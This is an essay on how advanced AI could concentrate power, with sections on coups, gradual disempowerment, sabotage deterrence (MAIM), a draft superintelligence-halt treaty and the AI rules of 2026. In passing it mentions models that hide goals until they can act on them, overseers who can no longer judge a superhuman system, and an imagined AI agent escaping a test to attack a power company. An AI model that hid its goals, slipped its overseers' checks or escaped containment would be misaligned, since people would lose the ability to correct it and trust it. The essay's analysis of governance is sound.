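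This is a threat model, so it describes how a coup could happen without measuring how likely one is. Parts of it have some experimental support, since researchers have built models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that a coup of this kind would need AI far beyond what existed then. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a system that used computation as efficiently as a human brain. The range is so wide mostly because nobody knows how much computation a brain does.

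Obedient machines could also be made to follow the law. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) considers military and police systems that obey a constitution and prevent anyone from building systems that don't. An army like that might be a more reliable check on a president than human soldiers, who sometimes follow illegal orders. But if the constitution were bad, the army would be hard to get rid of. So whether AI brings the army and the economy under one person depends more on who controls the systems than on how capable they are. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

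The most ambitious versions of the argument concern the whole world, and all of them are conjecture. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that whoever controls an AI far more capable than any human might gradually become something like a world government, though it warns that its ideas have not been deeply vetted. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a possible world where defence becomes so much easier than attack that several powers survive indefinitely. Each could be a dictatorship, safe from the others. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) explores how human-level AI could concentrate the global economy and break democratic institutions, but calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

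### Checks that depend on the same overseers

A very capable system might weaken several checks even if nobody used it to seize power. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution holding a limited public office with a fixed mandate. Humans can override the AI, and the arrangement lapses unless they renew it. Rost assumes the system at least tries to do its job and applies six tests: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct the system or shut it down, non-domination, limits on its scope, and how well everything else would work if it failed.

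In existing institutions, when one check is weak, the others go on working. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, for example, legislators can still question its governor and see whether inflation is on target, and politicians can eventually appoint somebody else.

Rost argues that this would stop being true if the system were far enough ahead of its overseers. The overseers could not follow its explanations, tell whether it had caused the results it claimed, or be sure that their sanctions would work. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would then fail together, because all three require overseers who can judge what the system is doing.

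If three checks each miss an abuse one time in ten and fail independently, all three miss it only one time in a thousand (0.1³). But if all three depend on the same ability to understand the AI system, and overseers lack that ability one time in ten, all three miss the abuse at least one time in ten. A country with three such checks could therefore be little better protected than a country with one.

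Rost also expects the office to grow. Legislatures that see it do well may give it more work, each time by a democratic vote. A crisis may push it beyond its mandate, and afterwards people may be too grateful to object. The boundaries of the mandate are also likely to be vague, since managing water supplies soon involves decisions about farming. Power in one domain can spread to others in these ways without anyone planning it.

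Rost's argument is conceptual. His real cases show that separate checks sometimes work and sometimes don't, but they can't show that the checks would fail together in a situation that has never existed. Rost considers the objection that his tests guarantee the result, because they come from theories that require citizens to understand their rulers. He replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. They do, but tests that distinguish well between courts and central banks can still rule out a superhuman official by definition.

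Overseers may also need less understanding than Rost supposes. They could use other AI systems to examine the one they oversee, and Rost accepts that several systems checking one another might change the analysis. Those systems would have to be independent, since three models from one company could have the same fault or favor the same people. Capability also doesn't by itself give a model power over anyone. A model that predicts floods very accurately, by methods nobody understands, dominates no one until somebody puts it in charge of the dams or officials become afraid to disagree with it.

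Still, some of the gap already exists between regulators and companies. Segal thinks the leading AI companies understand the technology better than their regulators do. The US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

### Losing influence without a master

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without a coup or a single very powerful system. They think the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well because people steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on human work, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to cooperate.

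If AI does most of the work more cheaply than people, they lose wages, and with them much of their influence as customers. A government that gets its taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what citizens want. The companies can spend their profits on shaping laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. A firm that keeps humans in charge on principle may lose its business to one that doesn't. People might stay comfortable but decide less and less or, worse, be unable to afford land, energy or other basic resources because AI systems can make more profitable use of them.

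*Gradual Disempowerment* offers a theory, with some statistics about the starting point. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of American GDP, and labour's share has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. These figures indicate how much economic power people could lose, but they are not evidence that the loss has begun.

It is also unclear whether the result would always be domination. If companies, officials and machines each respond to competition and nobody is in control, people may have no master, just as a worker between jobs has no master yet. But they would be very vulnerable to anyone who gained control, and a republican can object to that vulnerability without treating the economy as an agent.

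In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that makes matters worse and ignore feedback that would slow the process, such as people fighting back. This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that losses in one system make it harder to resist in the others, but they don't say how much resistance would be enough.

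The disagreement is easier to see with a simple loop. Suppose AI companies gain 10 units of economic power, each unit brings them *a* units of political power, and each unit of that brings *b* more units of economic power. After one round they gain another 10*ab*. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the further gains are 2.5, then about 0.6, and so on, and the total levels off at

10 / (1 − *ab*) = 10 / 0.75 ≈ 13.3.

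If *a* and *b* are both 1.1, the further gains are 12.1, then about 14.6, and they keep growing. Resistance therefore only has to keep *ab* below 1, which it can do without stopping every conversion of money into political power. Limits on lobbying, for example, reduce *a*, and competition law reduces *b*.

Neither side has estimated these rates. Jedlička relies mostly on history and social theory, and he describes his historical analogies as mainly heuristic. Resistance might also come suddenly or too late, which a constant rate cannot represent.

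### Users, workers and citizens

All these arguments treat AI as one large source of power. Someone who has a problem with a particular AI system may do better to ask who runs it and what they can do to her. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, distinguishes the power that algorithms give companies over individual users from the power that algorithms give companies and outsiders over political communities.

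Most of Hamilton's individual cases are small. A man shopping secretly for an engagement ring uses a private browser because advertisements on a shared device could spoil the surprise. A teenager changes how she treats her friends to improve her position in Snapchat's friend rankings. More seriously, social media companies can change what millions of people see. In a Facebook experiment, people who saw more negative posts expressed more negative emotion.

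Hamilton acknowledges newer research that eases some fears about social media, but says the power to influence people is enough for domination. Yet if changing a feed hardly alters what people believe, a company has little power over their beliefs, whether or not it uses that power. The research could still have missed a power that companies hold in reserve, since it mostly shows what feeds do now, not what they could do if an owner tried to swing an election. Even if companies do have this power, showing people one true story more often than another is not clearly interference in Pettit's sense, whereas misrepresenting people's options would be.

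The political cases are harder to dismiss. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred and genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and Facebook's executives had to decide whether to allow this. Elon Musk, who owns X, agreed to the Turkish government's demand to restrict some posts before an important election. The people most affected had no say in either decision.

These two kinds of power need different remedies. Users can get some control from a "Not Interested" button, a setting that stops apps from tracking them, or an explanation of why they are seeing something, but none of these would have helped a Rohingya villager who had never opened Facebook. Hamilton wants to counter political domination with institutions that can hold companies to account across borders, and gives the European Union as a model.

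Hamilton does not discuss workers, but they fit neither group. The system that ranks the employee may come from a software company abroad, but the owner decides whether to dismiss her because of her ranking. Neither a button that hides unwanted posts nor a treaty between governments about election interference would help her. She needs a right to see the ranking, and she needs a tribunal that can overturn the dismissal, as she would have before the firm bought any AI.

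These cases cannot be completely separated. Hamilton says that individual and political domination reinforce each other. A user who deletes her accounts will still live under politicians whom other people elected after using the same platforms. Leaving is also hard when email and shared documents run on a company's servers. Separate remedies can still be worth having, but control over one's own feed does not substitute for control over the company.

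Algorithms don't fit easily under Pettit's definition, which requires an agent. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate anyone, although they can transmit the will of the people who made them. This seems right for a news feed or a staff ranking, where the complaint is against the company or the owner. Rost's imagined official is different because it makes its own decisions.

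### What slows conversion down

Turning better models into power over people also requires chip factories and data centres, which take months or years to build. People can see them being built, and some American communities have already opposed new ones. Forethought thinks the countries that make chips and chip-making machines, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, would keep substantial bargaining power early in a period of very rapid AI progress, because nobody can quickly replace their factories.

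Law can keep a useful system from gaining authority over decisions. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court also required warnings about the program's limits. This protection was imperfect, because the developer treated the program's workings as a trade secret and the court could not make it reveal them. It also depended on judges being able and willing to disagree with the program.

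Organisations are slow too. A civil servant who doubts that an order is legal can ask questions, lose the file or resign. Davidson regards this ability to resist as one of the main things that distribute power today, and fears that governments will replace such people with AI because it looks cheaper and more efficient. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to do the same. Jedlička expects countries and industries to adopt AI at different speeds, and some to change course after a backlash. Much of this argument depends on how fast adoption happens, which none of these works measures.

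The physical limits may also matter less than they seem to. Davidson worries most about AI systems that improve their own software, because that would not require new chips. His personal estimate of the chance of a very rapid, self-reinforcing advance within five years is perhaps 50 per cent. A company that made its models much better on computers it already owned would not need planning permission for a new building or face neighbours' objections to one.

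## What do rules that cover only AI leave in place?

Governments and researchers have looked to rules about AI itself where ordinary obstacles, such as planning permission, are too weak to slow AI. An AI-only rule is a law, treaty or voluntary commitment that limits or shares AI capability but does not cover other sources of power, such as money and armies.

To judge a rule that covers only AI, it helps to ask who has power over whom once it applies, which choices that power covers, who controls the people holding it, and how easily anyone can convert it into power elsewhere. Suppose a regulator must test each new model before anyone may sell it. The regulator gains power over AI companies, but only over their sales, and a court can overrule it. The companies keep their money and can spend it on lobbying the politicians who appoint the regulator.

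### Holding rivals level by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how great powers might hold one another back without a treaty. (This Schmidt is Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, not the philosopher who discusses the gunslingers.) Hendrycks and colleagues start from the premise that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would endanger a country's rivals, because the country might use it to dominate them or might lose control of it. Rather than wait for either, the rivals would sabotage the project, and everyone would know this in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD).

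Suppose Chinese spies learn that an American company is about to hand all its research to 10,000 copies of an AI system, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. China could start by blackmailing an employee into corrupting the training data, so that the next model performs poorly for no apparent reason. If that failed, it could openly use malicious software against the data centre's cooling or power station, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The United States could do the same to China. Burying a data centre would make it safer, but construction could take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in. Each government should therefore expect a bid for a decisive lead to fail, and so should not attempt one.

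MAIM gives each superpower power over the other's most ambitious AI projects, limited only by its own government's judgement. A project may be sabotaged if "*any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". This is still mutual domination, though it has an advantage over nuclear deterrence because sabotage can stop a dangerous system before it exists, whereas nuclear retaliation comes only after an attack. But hackers who can shut down a data centre's power station can also black out nearby towns for reasons unrelated to AI.

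To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities, agreeing on which acts count as more serious, and letting AI inspectors report whether a site is making forbidden models without revealing anything else about it. They also mention a joint off-switch. If the switch could stop only the kinds of training both sides had agreed to ban, it would be much closer to a law than a standing threat of attack is.

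Even a perfect off-switch would leave many sources of power in place. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep competing in drones, chip manufacturing and the use of AI throughout their economies. They expect economic power to depend on chips as well as models, so equally good models wouldn't make two countries equal. MAIM would do no more for smaller countries than nuclear parity did, since either superpower could still use its AI to pressure a country such as Kenya, as long as its rival didn't feel threatened.

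In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that MAIM would work even between the superpowers. He argues that neither could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to attack, because superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and in some fields long before others. Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, and a mistake could start a war. He also points out that nuclear deterrence rested on each side's ability to retaliate, not on a constant threat to strike first.

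Mazarr would have both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress, and disperse and protect their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They want data centres to stay vulnerable, as the 1972 treaty kept cities vulnerable to missiles. Mazarr's plan is safer if AI advances gradually. But if one country could suddenly pull far ahead, well-protected data centres would help it do so, and its rival would have only a promise to rely on. Both plans aim to prevent war and sudden conquest, and a country could follow either plan fully while threatening its neighbours with tariffs.

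### A halt that two governments would run

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would stop countries from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone.

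The main limits are on training, which they measure by the number of arithmetical operations a computer performs.

| Size of a new training run | What the draft treaty requires |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10²² operations | Nothing |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Reporting, monitoring and approval in advance |
| Above 10²⁴ | A ban, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable, and would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to stay in a monitored building.

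An Executive Council would govern all this, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. It would appoint the head of the technical body that enforces the limits, and either member could veto that body's decisions. Suppose a Brazilian hospital group wants to train a model on its patients' records, using 5 × 10²² operations. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing. Under the draft, either "may withhold approval or require modifications", with no grounds specified. If Brazil were in a dispute with China over soybeans at the time, the Brazilian government might well settle it to get the run approved. The United States and China would each gain a new power over Brazil, which previously needed nobody's approval for such a run, and they could easily use it to gain power over trade.

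Brazil could refuse to join, but countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks, then air strikes, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The draft requires these "Protective Actions" to be necessary and proportionate, and forbids using them to change a government or take territory. But the Council decides whether an attack met these conditions, and both of its members must agree. The United States seems unlikely to vote to condemn its own air strike. Either member could also block a surprise inspection of its own sites.

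This strengthens an objection that some supporters of a ban on superintelligence have raised. Everyone shares the risks of superintelligence, but if two countries control it, they will get most of the benefits and make sure nobody else can catch up. The nuclear powers did something similar when they agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but that only kept other countries from having certain weapons, whereas a monopoly on superintelligence could keep them from inventing things.

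The objection is weaker during the halt, because the United States and China couldn't build superintelligence either. It matters most when the halt ends, because the two governments could amend the treaty without a vote of the other members, and so decide when to start again and who may take part. Scher and colleagues suggest that a cautious project under global monitoring might be one of the conditions for lifting the ban, but nothing in the draft would require the Council to set that condition.

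The reasons for giving two countries so much control are that no agreement could work without them, and that a treaty is easier to change quickly if fewer governments have to agree. The first is a good reason to give both countries a veto, but not to deny everyone else a vote. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also favours the nuclear powers, but a majority of all its members must approve any amendment. The second reason is weaker, because the draft already lets the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately for thirty days in an emergency, so permanent amendments can wait for a vote. The draft also allows the Council to expand, but only if its existing members agree.

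Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty carries some risk of authoritarianism, but they argue that the alternative is worse. Without a halt, they say, control of superintelligence might end up with between one and ten people, probably at a private company. A Brazilian could accept this and sign, choosing two powerful governments bound by at least some rules over whoever won the race. If the treaty prevented even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, a great deal of domination might be worth accepting. But a wider vote and a right of appeal against the inspectors would reduce that domination without allowing anybody to train a larger model.

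### When states are equal and their citizens aren't

Both proposals are mainly about relations between states. Multi-sovereign deterrence, a 2026 proposal, starts from the worry that power would concentrate inside each state even if all states had equally capable AI.

If two countries have the same models and the same number of chips, they can still differ in how much they let the AI decide alone. In one, a civil servant might check every decision the AI makes about a benefit claim, a building permit or a weapons order. In the other, nobody checks, so that country builds and arms faster. The first country's government could then start removing its civil servants to keep up, even if nobody there wants a dictatorship. After a few years, neither government would depend on many people who might strike or resign. Parity between the countries does not prevent this, and it may even make the race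 tighter, since with equal technology the only way to get ahead is to use it with less restraint.

The proposed remedy is to reduce the pressure to compete. A new international organisation would hold most of the world's advanced chips in a few remote places, develop AI there and monitor how members use it. Because the organisation could itself become tyrannical, perhaps 30 per cent of its members, acting together, could switch off its computers. As a last resort, states with the means could bomb the computers. Members' shares of computing capacity would eventually depend partly on population and need, not just on who was ahead when the organisation started.

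This spreads control much more widely than the two-member Council does. With 100 members, Brazil could stop a dangerous project if it found 29 allies. But those 30 could also threaten to switch off the computers that run other members' hospitals unless they got a better price for their oil. An off-switch that a small minority can use protects people from whoever runs the organisation, but it also lets the minority coerce them. The switch would be safe only if the rules specified what it is for and somebody other than the 30 decided whether they had used it properly.

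It is also unclear how much the plan would help citizens against their own governments. It would give governments less reason to replace their officials with AI, but some rulers would want to do this even without foreign competition, because officials can resign. Each country's share of chips would go to its government, so if shares were based on population, a dictator with more subjects would get more computing capacity. Monitoring might reveal that he was using it to spy on them, but whether anyone could stop him would depend on whether the rules treated spying on one's own citizens as misuse.

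### The rules of 2026

None of these proposals is in force. The rules that governments and companies have actually adopted are much more modest.

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed set of rules that covers only AI. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Companies whose models were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations normally have extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. (The halt treaty would ban training runs a tenth that size.) Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

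By republican standards this is a good sort of power, because it covers a limited range of choices and an independent court can review it. But while the Commission can order an American company to take a dangerous model off the market, it can't make the company keep supplying a useful one, so European hospitals that depend on American AI are as vulnerable to being cut off as before. The Act also doesn't cover military uses.

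Another part of the Act covers systems that rank employees. The EU agreed this year to delay the main duties in this part until December 2027. They would help an employee whose boss uses such a system, because he would have to tell her about it and have a person oversee it. They wouldn't require him to have a good reason for dismissing her. Most European countries have employment laws that do, and where an employee is protected from her boss's whims, it is mainly because of those laws.

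The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. According to the Associated Press, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed an agreement under which the companies promised to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The promises are voluntary, and no court can enforce them. An auditor may well find problems that a company would have missed, and a company that publicly broke its word would lose some esteem, which Pettit allows can be a real check. But if a company decides that a faster release is worth the embarrassment, the accord gives nobody the power to stop it. Even with the promises in writing, people outside the company still depend on its goodwill, as the slave depended on the kindly master's.

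The agreement between the United States and China is weaker still, though it may be more useful. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of it. The two governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The American text uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi would take it further in Shenzhen the following week. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release and to go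 on competing.

This does not limit what either country may build, and Trump has said he is reluctant to add new guardrails because he wants to keep the American lead. The channel could still prevent a disaster. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test and broke into an American power company, a quick call might persuade Washington that it was an accident. Such a call matters more if each government suspects the other of planning sabotage. It would make both countries safer, but each would remain just as able to harm the other, and it would do little for a third country whose power company the agent attacked next.

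Companies also limit who can use their most capable tools. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety rules, and that only a small group of testers would get full access to those abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. There is a strong case for this restriction, since a tool that finds weaknesses in software helps attackers as well as defenders, and giving it to everyone would be dangerous.

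But somebody has to decide who may use the tool. A bank with access can find and repair security flaws in its systems before criminals find them. A hospital without access has to hope that somebody else will find its flaws and tell it. OpenAI plans to let more organisations in, but an applicant it turns down, whether a hospital or a foreign government, has no right to a hearing. The restriction therefore protects most people from one another but makes them depend on a company. A public body that published its criteria and heard appeals could keep the tool away from criminals equally well. It would probably be slower, which is a serious drawback when attackers are quick.

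### Does a narrow rule preserve the advantages it leaves alone?

Critics of AI-only rules say that a cap on AI favors whoever is already ahead in other areas. A country with a large navy, a strong currency and the best existing models loses little if everyone agrees not to build better ones. Defenders reply that a rule can be worth having even if it leaves other inequalities in place. The laws that made rape within marriage a crime left many wives much poorer than their husbands, but few people would say that was a reason not to pass them.

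The defenders are right that, in general, leaving an advantage in place isn't an objection to a rule. It becomes one if the advantage would otherwise have shrunk. The draft halt treaty could preserve such an advantage. Some existing models took more than its limit of 10²⁴ operations to train. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that. Countries that already had such models could go on using them, but a newcomer couldn't train one as large, and the treaty would give it no right to use anybody else's. Better methods would help the newcomer for a while, since the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year, but the treaty would ban the research that produces those methods.

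A calculation shows when the critics' complaint holds. Suppose a strong country leads a weaker one by 20 units of power outside AI and by 10 in AI, and can dominate it if the total lead is above 15. These figures are invented, and Dahl's doubts about adding up different kinds of power apply to them, but the example distinguishes three cases.

| AI lead over the next three years, if there is no rule | Total lead in three years, no rule | If a rule freezes AI today | If a rule makes AI equal |
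| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grows by 10 a year | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Stays the same | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Shrinks by 10 a year, until the weaker country is 20 ahead in AI | 0 | 30 | 20 |

In the top row, the rule is well worth having. It doesn't free the weaker country, since even equal AI leaves a lead of 20, but it keeps the lead from becoming two or three times as large. In the bottom row, the critics are right, because the weaker country could have used AI to escape domination, and either rule would prevent that. The persistence claim holds under every rule in the table, but we can't use it to decide which rules to support.

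Which row is realistic depends partly on how a country hopes to catch up. The draft treaty limits training but allows continued use of current models, so India could still gain a great deal under a halt by using existing AI in its farms, clinics and courts. A country that hoped to overtake everybody by inventing better AI would lose its chance. If Mazarr is right that AI will spread slowly and unevenly, the top row is less likely than Hendrycks and colleagues fear, but still too likely for a government to ignore.

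The defenders' other argument is that AI is easier to check than power in general. Nobody could verify a treaty that made countries equally rich or equally influential, but inspectors can count chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone who hid that many from the inspectors and trained a model at the limit of 10²⁴ would need

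10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years, even if the chips never stopped. That makes small-scale cheating nearly pointless.

But this advantage doesn't last by itself. If methods kept improving threefold a year, after five years the same model would need 3⁵ = 243 times less computation, and the hidden chips could train it in three days. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. Their treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers in other countries, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. It would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, which would give a researcher some defence against her own government. But the treaty would now partly regulate people, including those who had never broken it. A Canadian engineer's job prospects could depend on how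 the American and Chinese governments viewed her previous work.

Critics and defenders of a narrow rule both have to compare what would happen to particular people with the rule and without it. It isn't enough for critics to list what the rule leaves out, or for defenders to say that it was never meant to do everything. The same rule may affect different people differently. A halt could save China from an American lead that was about to become overwhelming, and save the United States from a Chinese one, while leaving Brazil to ask two governments for permission it didn't need before.
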